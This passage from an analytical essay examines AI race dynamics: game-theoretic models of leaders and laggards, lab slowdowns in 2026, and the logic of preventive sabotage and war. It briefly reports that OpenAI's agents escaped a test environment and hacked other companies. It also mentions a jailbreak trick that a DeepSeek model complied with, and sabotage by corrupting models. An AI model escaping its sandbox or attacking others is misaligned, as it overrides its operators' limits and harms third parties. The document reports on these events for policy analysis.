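In this model, where a tied race is riskier than a lopsided one, the difference is at most a few percentage points. Once the trailing state decides to deploy, a lopsided race becomes six times as dangerous as a tied one. These figures are best cases, because Stafford and colleagues use the safest equilibrium wherever the model has more than one.

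But in this example, the trailing state deploys only when enmity is above about 0.79, meaning that it considers defeat almost four fifths as bad as the disaster. Few governments should feel that way about losing to a rival if the disaster is human extinction, but many more might if it is a terrible accident that both countries would survive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* makes a similar point about the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which can also describe a disaster from which society would eventually recover.

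### The frustrated but capable laggard

Stafford and colleagues illustrate their result with runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have a good chance of winning honestly, so they are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught. Runners who are far behind give up. Those in between are the most tempted to cut across the field, because they can still win but only by cheating.

In the model, a state so far behind that even a reckless attempt would almost certainly fail has no reason to make one, so the race is often safest when the gap is that large. If this state begins to catch up, the danger rises before it falls again.

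Enmity also affects how much risk a trailing state will take. Stafford and colleagues think that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Russia might rush out a dangerous version of its own, but Britain would be unlikely to, because an American success would do it little harm. A reckless trailing state can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster that hurts them both.

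Most of this holds under changes to the model. The pattern remains when an accident harms only the state that caused it, and also when even the highest knowledge level carries some risk. As an example of the first kind of risk, the paper cites the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

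In a race among three states, the risk is lowest with one leader and two trailing states if enmity or performance is fairly low, and with a three-way tie if both are high. At levels in between, two leaders and one trailing state can be safer than either. A coalition that helps one trailing state catch up but leaves another behind might therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how hostile the states are.

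Making the technology safer can also backfire. In another example, enmity is 0.3, and both states always deploy their most capable version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state may wait instead. A safety advance that lowers the risk from 18 to 16 percent could therefore lead the trailing state to deploy a system that is still dangerous. Larger advances still help, and advances of any size are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are then deploying risky versions anyway.

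Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding from their model that other countries should help a hostile trailing state catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that its rival gives up. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying the riskiest technology. Their model also leaves out much that would matter for a policy of helping either state, such as the possibility that one attacks the other to keep it from catching up.

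### Why the two models disagree

In both models, the trailing side is willing to take more risk than the leader. They disagree about whether it ever gets the chance.

Armstrong and colleagues model the race as a single comparison of scores. A long lead protects the leader because its rival would have to drop too many precautions to overtake it. No team can wait and learn, so a team that is level with its rival can't hope to win safely later. All the danger comes from the leader's fear of the team behind, and a longer lead reduces that fear. It is less certain whether a real leader would use its lead to take more precautions.

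In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a long lead gives much less protection, because a reckless attempt by the trailing state may succeed before the leader has mastered the technology. Waiting makes the technology safer, but a state gains much from waiting only if it has a decent chance of finishing first. Tied states have that chance, while the trailing state expects the leader to finish first and so has less reason to wait.

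When the trailing state catches up, it moves from level 1 to level 2, so it understands the technology better as well as being closer to its rival. That better understanding explains a good deal of the improvement. If both states instead start at level 1 in the example with an enmity of 0.9, they are tied and both wait. But one of them almost always reaches level 2 first, which creates the same dangerous gap. The overall risk of disaster is 41 percent, no better than if one state had been ahead from the start. A tie is safe in this example only if both sides already know how to deploy the technology with little risk.

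This matters for proposals to make AI races safer by keeping them close. Giving the trailing side the leader's safety methods could move it from the reckless group to the careful one. Slowing the leader until its rival catches up would make the race just as close, but neither side would become more competent.

The better model for AI depends on what the competitors are trying to do. When companies compete to release the best product, customers can compare the systems, so a trailing company usually gains little by rushing out a worse one. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is closer to this case, although real customers don't all switch to the winner. When states compete for a military advantage, a half-tested cyberweapon might work even if the rival has a better one, so the trailing side's own recklessness matters more. Enmity is also likely to be higher between rival governments than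 between companies whose employees move from one to another.

Neither model lets a competitor choose how much effort to put into research. Stafford and colleagues suspect that if a race could end with one side giving up, effort and corner-cutting would both peak when that side was close to giving up, much as effort can in Hörner's model.

### Do people who are behind gamble?

Writers on AI often take it for granted that a laggard will be desperate enough to take more risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, assumes that a trailing state is tempted to cut corners. Theory outside AI gives this view some support. In ice hockey, a team that is one goal down in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes it more likely to concede a goal, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one.

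In *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) models an endless research race between two competitors who choose between methods with more and less predictable results. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the more predictable method and the trailing competitor chooses the less predictable one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* similarly finds that in a two-stage race, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that need the same effort on average.

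Close rivals may also take risks. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) presents a related model in which patient players are cautious when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a simple condition, both players also take risks when neither is far ahead. One of them then soon becomes dominant, so a close race of this kind would tend not to stay close.

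*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets competitors quit, unlike the models of Cabral and Anderson. Two competitors pay a running cost to stay in the contest, and at any moment only the one in front can win. Each can make steady progress or use a risky method. While it stays in, the follower always uses the risky method, even if this brings less progress on average, because steady progress at the leader's speed would never put it in front. It quits once it falls far enough behind.

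The larger the prize is relative to the running cost, the further behind the follower can fall before it quits. As the prize becomes enormous, the follower stops quitting and gambles however far behind it is. The leader may also gamble when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to force it out. This happens if the risky method brings somewhat more progress on average, but not enough for the leader to use it without a rival.

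In Liu's model, a follower that would have quit in the earlier patent-race models has a reason to stay because it can take a risky shortcut. The shortcut therefore makes a lopsided race both more dangerous and more competitive.

But a failed gamble in these models mainly hurts the gambler, whereas one with AI may hurt everyone. This should discourage a trailing side from gambling if it isn't very hostile. By the rule derived above, a side that would otherwise certainly lose should gamble at an enmity of 0.5 only if victory is more likely than disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, it should gamble if victory is more than a ninth as likely as disaster.

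### Evidence from weightlifting

Researchers can see how much risk weightlifters choose to take because lifters announce each weight before attempting it. Each lifter has six attempts across two types of lift, and only the best successful lift of each type counts towards the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the weights that the same athlete announced at different ranks in the same competition.

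Weightlifters took more risk when they were behind, but only up to a point. The weights they announced increased as their rank fell from first to sixth, where they tried at least 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first. This is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place, the extra weight shrank, and lifters ranked below seventeenth took about as much risk as the leader. In a simpler estimate, the extra weight at sixth place was only about 0.9 kilograms, but it rose and fell with rank in the same way.

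The prizes seem to explain part of this pattern. In the simpler estimate, the largest jumps between neighbouring ranks came between first and second place and between third and fourth. A lifter in fourth place has much to gain from moving up one place, because third place wins a medal. This lifter seems to be in much the same position as Stafford and colleagues' runner who is behind but still has a chance.

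The extra risk was small, however. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about one percentage point, so a lifter in sixth place accepted only about two points more risk of failure than the same lifter would in first. This supports the idea that people who are behind take more chances, but doesn't show that they become desperate.

Genakos and Pagliero also looked at how close the nearest rivals were. Most lifters had close rivals both above and below them. Lifters with a close rival above and a distant one below took more risk than this group, announcing 1.2 kilograms more, while those with a distant rival above and a close one below took less, announcing 1.2 kilograms less. Lifters also took more risk when more than half of their competitors were within 10 kilograms of them.

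Armstrong and colleagues predict the opposite reaction in AI, where a close pursuer makes the leader take more risks with safety. A weightlifter can protect a lead by choosing a weight they are almost certain to lift, but an AI developer that adds a month of tests gives its pursuer a month to catch up. If caution also protected a lead in AI, perhaps because customers quickly abandoned any company that had a serious accident, a close race could make the leader safer.

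Leaders may also make more mistakes without choosing to take more risk. At the same weight, a lifter was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Lifters also did worse in more prestigious competitions, and allowing for tiredness barely changed the effect of rank. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely cause is psychological pressure. It is hard to know whether this applies to an AI laboratory, where thousands of people work for months rather than one person for a few seconds.

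### An experiment with a simplified AI race

In the most direct test, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people responded both to being behind and to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A model with a small set of conditional strategies reproduced the results, so the players' attitudes to risk can't explain everything. Part of the danger came from players reacting to each other, which can happen whether or not the race is close.

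The rules of the game help to explain why falling behind made people less careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, sets out the payoffs for each round:

| Own choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe development always gives a higher payoff within a round. At the end of the race, the winner faces a possible setback, which becomes more likely with each unsafe choice it has made. If the players tie, both face this risk. A player who loses the race does not face it, however many unsafe choices it made.

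Under this rule, a player who expects to lose has little reason to avoid choosing Unsafe to catch up, because the accumulated risk will matter only if the attempt succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues similarly assume that only the winner's safety matters, but in the experiment a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. A real developer that falls behind and releases a dangerous system can cause an accident without taking the lead, and the accident may harm its own country as well as its rival's. If the experiment had also penalized losers for their unsafe choices, players who were behind would have had more reason to be careful.

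## Would a clear leader use its lead to slow down?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions because its rival can't catch it. The main policy case for a lopsided race is similar, that a comfortable lead gives the leader time for safety. But a leader can also use that time to get further ahead, or it may decide that its rival is still too close for it to slow down.

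### The case for a long American lead

Anthropic makes this case in a policy paper, *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls on advanced chips and stops Chinese developers from copying American models through fraudulent accounts. By 2028 the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

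Anthropic wants the United States to have a long lead over China mainly to keep an authoritarian government from having the most powerful AI, but it also thinks a long lead would be safer. It argues that when rivals are nearly level, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead of one or two years would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

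The paper's evidence on safety mostly concerns how careful Chinese developers are. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When a US government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But the Chinese laboratories were behind at the time, so trailing developers taking fewer precautions would explain these figures equally well, and they don't show that a close race made anyone careless.

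A long national lead would also do little to reduce competition inside the United States. In Anthropic's preferred future, a small number of American laboratories share the frontier, so each would still have close rivals. The American lead is still growing in 2028 in that future, and it would probably be shrinking if the leader were giving up much speed for safety. The paper explains why extra time would be useful, but gives little reason to think the leader would use its lead to slow down.

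Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he isn't convinced a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk. This objection is weak because the finding concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the lead. Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a gap can be riskier than a tie, would have supported Ding better.

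Ding's point about chip controls is stronger. If the United States and China ever agree to limit AI, they may want to check compliance through the chips, and China is less likely to cooperate while the United States is trying to cut off its chip supply. Ding accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but thinks Anthropic should admit this drawback.

Ding also doubts that a lead of a year or two would matter much, because electricity took decades to transform armies and Ding expects AI to spread slowly too. This may be true of factories and logistics, but some uses of AI need far less reorganisation. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of those bugs just as quickly.

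### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's model is a good test of the argument because the leader can choose whether to slow down. Two companies develop AI, and each can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold is the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle at a given date. It rises at a fixed speed, *g*, which is less than 1.

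There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced company passes it, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow as the frontier moves further past the threshold. If the companies pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the frontier, because the overly advanced system already exists.

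The companies can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*. But this slows the growth of their profits. If a company has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, the company earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$$

where *α* measures how much its own progress helps it and *β*, which is smaller, measures how much its rival's progress hurts it.

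The simplest case is a hazard that has the same value, *λ*, everywhere above the threshold. A company that slows from full speed to *g* while its rival races on gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each benefits from the other's slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh show that the outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two amounts:

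| Hazard | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both companies race, and they can't keep pacing together |
| Between the two amounts | Both companies may race, or they may pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | The companies may pace, but racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

These are equilibria in which each company bases its choices only on the current positions and ignores how they came about. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold equally damaging.

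In the middle range, both companies would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to, much like the two sides in Schelling's basic example.

### How pacing works

In the pacing equilibrium, two companies that are level race up to the threshold and then advance together as it rises. If they are slightly above it, both pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because they would have to wait too long for safety and be in danger the whole time.

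A company that is behind always races. The leader chooses how far past the threshold to run, then stops. If the threshold catches up with the leader before the follower does, the leader moves along with it while the follower closes the gap. If the follower catches up first, both wait for the threshold. Either way, they end up level and pace together from then on. The best distance for the leader may be zero, so that it stops at once, or so large that it never stops.

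Two evenly matched companies can hold back indefinitely in the middle range, because neither can get ahead without the other noticing and responding. Restraint therefore doesn't require a long lead, though the same two companies may also race.

A leader, by contrast, can't slow down without letting its rival catch up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which *α* is 2, *β* is 1, the threshold moves at half of full speed, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If both race forever, the leader's future profits are worth 0.345 times its current yearly profit, taking the model's unit of time as a year. If the leader slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, they are worth only 0.340 times that profit. Using the same formulas, they are worth 0.370 times that profit if the rival also slows down once it is level. The leader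 will therefore slow down if it trusts its rival to do the same once level, but not otherwise.

The model can also show how large a lead a company would be willing to give up. The table uses the same example with a constant hazard above the threshold. It measures each lead by how long a company at full speed would take to cover it. The model's units of time are arbitrary, so the leads can't be converted into months.

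| Hazard | Value to each level company if both race | Value to each if both pace | Largest lead a company would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Any |

In this model, a leader slows down because it fears a disaster. When the hazard is in the middle range, a company with a long lead is less willing to slow down than one with a short lead, because it would have to wait longer for its rival to draw level and would lose profit growth all that time. A leader on the threshold will slow down regardless of the size of its lead only if the hazard is above the upper boundary, which is 1 in this example.

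Some of the model's assumptions make leaders look less cautious than real ones might be. In the model, companies care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. The threshold also moves at the same speed whatever the companies do. A real leader could put some of its staff and chips into safety research, which would give it more reason to slow down. If the threshold moved at 0.8 of full speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.3.

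In this model, the leader also cannot slow its rival down. The most coherent version of Anthropic's argument depends on the leader being able to do so. If export controls slow Chinese developers, American ones can slow down by the same amount without losing their lead. The extra time then comes from the follower's weakness, and the leader needs to keep the controls in place for as long as it wants to go slowly.

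### Secret progress makes restraint harder

In the basic model, each company always knows how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a new system stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before deployment. The system earns nothing and creates no danger until it is deployed.

This delay makes cheating more attractive. Suppose both companies have promised to pace and one secretly goes at full speed. If the delay is *L*, the cheating company can gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival may then race as well, but it can't undo the lead. When the hazard is low, the companies can't sustain pacing however short the delay, and when the hazard is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is no longer than a certain limit.

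In the constant-hazard example, this limit is 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Even a little secrecy can therefore end mutual restraint when the danger is barely large enough to justify it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but each does better by cheating. In the model, this comparison fits the middle range only when the delay in observing a rival is over the limit. If companies can observe each other quickly, they don't gain by cheating, but each still needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

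Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. But their assumption that hidden systems are harmless is doubtful. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. If secret systems can cause disasters too, secret racing is somewhat less attractive than the model implies, because the danger begins earlier.

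### What AI companies did in 2026

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. According to Axios, the signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

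In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed steps that depend to different degrees on what rivals do. The only one Anthropic promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would make its conduct easier to check. Limits on the speed of progress would require agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government help because some forms of coordination might be illegal. A worldwide slowdown would require agreement with authoritarian governments and ways to verify that they complied.

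Anthropic went further in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei admitted that a leading company can pull others harder towards better safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

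This is some of the best evidence about how a leading developer behaves, because the delay was voluntary and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its closest rival were three months, the six-week delay would be nearly half of it.

But the delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the 14-day wait were repeated throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are median estimates from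 a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the six-week delay gives up less of the lead than the repeated 14-day waits, even though it sounds more dramatic.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how real the delay is. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one stage of training and moved on to the next, as it would have done anyway. Another thought a company's own staff would probably expose it if it made such a public promise and broke it. The outside evaluators could help verify the delay if they can see the training schedule and are free to report on it.

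Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This protects the public from misuse. However, if development continues during the pause, the gap widens between what a company has and what its rivals can see, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this gap is what makes restraint harder.

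Investors did not appear to object when Anthropic delayed training its latest model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and the rise may have had other causes. The same report cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a short delay, the company would still be improving its models faster than it was before it began calling for restraint.

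OpenAI also slowed down, pausing part of its frontier development after its agents broke out. Pachocki later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Neither company was far ahead of its rivals when it slowed down, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that danger can produce restraint even in a close race. These slowdowns don't show how either company would behave with a two-year lead, since no company has had one recently.

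### Would China pause too?

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would carry on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. A government that believes this has little reason to slow down, however long its lead, unless it is sure it can speed up again before China pulls ahead.

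Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide that time without giving up the American lead.

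That depends on who slows down. If American companies do and China does not, a 12-month lead allows at most 12 months of delay before China catches up. Stopping completely for one year or working at half speed for two would each use up that lead. Amodei estimates that the present lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the extra year or two would use up all of it and probably more. A two-year delay would use up even the 24-month lead in Anthropic's May paper.

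Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take much longer, many years of slower development, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. On this view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

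Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. If a few months are enough, a leader with a modest lead could slow down on its own. If it takes several years, no lead anyone expects would be long enough, so even a clear leader would need its rival's cooperation.

In a November essay, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, but that he warned against an American delay that China did not match. Anthropic's own six-week delay suggests that Amodei objects more to giving up the national lead than to taking precautions alone.

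China has reason to be suspicious of such proposals. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, from September 2026, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls, and promises that pacing would preserve the American lead. Beijing could easily see this as a request to accept second place permanently. China would find it much easier to accept a slowdown that let the trailing side catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, but Washington would find that much harder to accept.

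## Does a clear lead tempt the trailing side to attack?

A state that is falling behind and won't accept second place may consider using force to stop the leader. But fighting would harm both sides, and they could avoid that harm by making a deal. For example, the trailing state might agree not to attack the leader's data centres in return for a guaranteed share of the benefits of AI. Any explanation of a preventive attack must therefore include why the rivals would fail to reach a deal that both prefer to fighting.

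### Promises that power makes worthless

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states can fail to reach a peaceful bargain because no authority can hold them to their word. A state that is growing stronger can promise to stay generous, but both sides can foresee that once it is strong, it can get more by threatening war. The other state may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

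The declining state in Fearon's model fights because it expects a bad peace, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. It needn't hate its rival, and each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. Fearon gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a hard bargain. Similarly, China might attack American data centres without fearing an American invasion if it expected to have to give way on Taiwan, trade and much else.

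Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Two states divide a stream of benefits. A war destroys a fraction *d* of it for good, and the winner takes the rest. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*, and will soon be able to win with probability *p* + *Δ*. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

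$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the benefits and each side would have an even chance of winning. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 40 percent of the original benefits, which is half of the remaining 80. But suppose the rising state's chance of winning will soon be 90 percent. The rising state will then expect 72 percent from a war and won't settle for less, so the declining state can get at most 28 percent by waiting.

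Today, the rising state would be willing to promise the declining state 45 percent forever and keep 55 percent for itself. Both would do better than in a war, which would give them 40 percent each. But the rising state will want 72 percent once it is strong, so the declining state can't believe the promise and fights. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to rise only to 70 percent, the declining state could still hope for 44 percent later, so it would wait.

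Powell also gives a more general condition. Write *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) for what each state could secure by force at time *t*, *B* for the value of everything there is to divide, and *δ* for the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down if

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

The left side is the shift in power towards state 1, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the saving.

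The same condition applies to preemptive attack, because a state that holds back lets its rival strike first, which is also a sudden shift in power. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the benefits, striking first becomes irresistible when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if its rival does.

Speed matters because the rising state can give its rival a large share of the benefits each year while its advantage develops. If that takes eighteen months rather than thirty years, the rival receives only eighteen months' worth, which is poor compensation for permanent weakness.

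A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before one state develops it. But Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that the shift in power this requires may seem implausibly large, partly because a state that is losing ground can usually spend more on its forces. A trailing AI power can also spend more, but that won't close the gap if export controls stop it from buying the chips it needs.

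In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubts that power will shift so suddenly. He expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields. In Powell's model, however, how long the steps take matters more than how many there are, because a patient state looks ahead to where they lead. A thousand small advances in one year would alarm the trailing state almost as much as a single leap. The uneven arrival may be more reassuring, since a leader far ahead in software but not in biology or manufacturing would gain less power over its rival.

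### When an attack is worth its cost

A simplified rule with invented numbers can show how the size of the lead affects the decision. Let *q*₀ be the leader's chance of winning the race if nobody attacks, and *q*₁ its chance after an attack. *V* is the trailing side's loss from defeat, and *C* is the cost of attacking, retaliation included. The trailing side attacks if

$$(q_0 - q_1) \times V > C$$

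With *V* at 100 and *C* at 25, three races might look like this:

| Race | Leader's chance without an attack | Leader's chance after an attack | Gain from attacking | Does the trailing side attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.50 | 0.30 | 20 | No |
| Clear lead | 0.90 | 0.50 | 40 | Yes |
| Overwhelming lead | 0.99 | 0.95 | 4 | No |

In a close race, the trailing side already has an even chance of winning, so it has less to gain from an attack. If the leader is overwhelmingly ahead, an attack barely changes the result. The danger may therefore be greatest when the gap is moderate, as is the temptation to deploy an unsafe system in Stafford and colleagues' model.

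The result for the close race is the least certain, because it assumes an attack would leave the leader with a 30 percent chance. If an attack left the leader with less than 25 percent, the trailing side would gain from attacking in the close race too.

A natural way to judge the effect of an attack is to ask how long it would delay the leader. Suppose that a lead of *g* months gives the leader a chance of winning equal to 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*/4)), where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. Level rivals then have a 50 percent chance each, and a lead of nine months gives about 90 percent. With *V* still at 100, the trailing side's gains from attacking are:

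| Lead before the attack | Attack delays the leader by 3 months | By 12 months | By 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 45 | 50 |
| 6 months | 14 | 64 | 81 |
| 12 months | 5 | 45 | 91 |
| 24 months | 0 | 4 | 50 |

On this assumption, an attack changes the odds most when the lead is half as long as the delay, because it turns the lead into an equally long deficit. If the penalty for attacking is 25, causing a three-month delay is never worthwhile, while causing a 12-month delay is worthwhile against any lead of up to about 16 months. A cyberattack that ruins one training run might cause the three-month delay, and destroying chip factories might cause a longer one. But destroying factories would provoke much harsher retaliation, so the penalty would be well above 25.

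The table also leaves out retaliation in kind. If the victim strikes back at the attacker's data centres and causes the same delay, the attacker has gained nothing. This prospect should restrain a state that might win the race, but much less so a state so far behind that it expects to lose anyway. That difference is a better reason than the size of the swing for thinking that close rivals will leave each other alone.

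Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it creates a serious risk of war between great powers. They allow exceptions if rivals don't understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or rivals believe they can still win. Only the last seems likely to hold for long, and it requires a close race.

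They also explain why a nuclear-armed leader might not deter an attack. A rival could reason that neither side wants a nuclear war, so a conflict started by cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres would stay limited. In Powell's model, the rival would have to believe this to attack, because no shift in power is large enough to justify a war that destroys half of the benefits or more. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than that.

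### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to attack a rival's AI project if it is a bid for dominance. They write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so they expect the state to disable the project first. They think this threat could help keep the peace, because governments that expect such an attack should be deterred from seeking dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

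*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a model, and then to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that sabotage is feasible because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

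The comparison with the Cold War is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack on a project that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Such an attack is mostly preventive, though advocates often call it preemptive. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Mazarr makes the more fundamental objection that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the normal response to a rival's progress.

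Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for a danger that any race to superintelligence creates. They argue that states will want to sabotage such projects with or without a doctrine, so it is better for governments to discuss what would provoke an attack, begin with mild sabotage, and allow inspections of each other's work. This is a reasonable defence of the talks and inspections but a weaker one of the threat, since a government that publicly promises to attack may find it harder to hold back when the evidence is unclear.

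### Whom can the threat deter?

In the first prominent reply, RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that MAIM would be credible or stable. According to Mazarr's later summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other for a decisive moment that is hard to recognise, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

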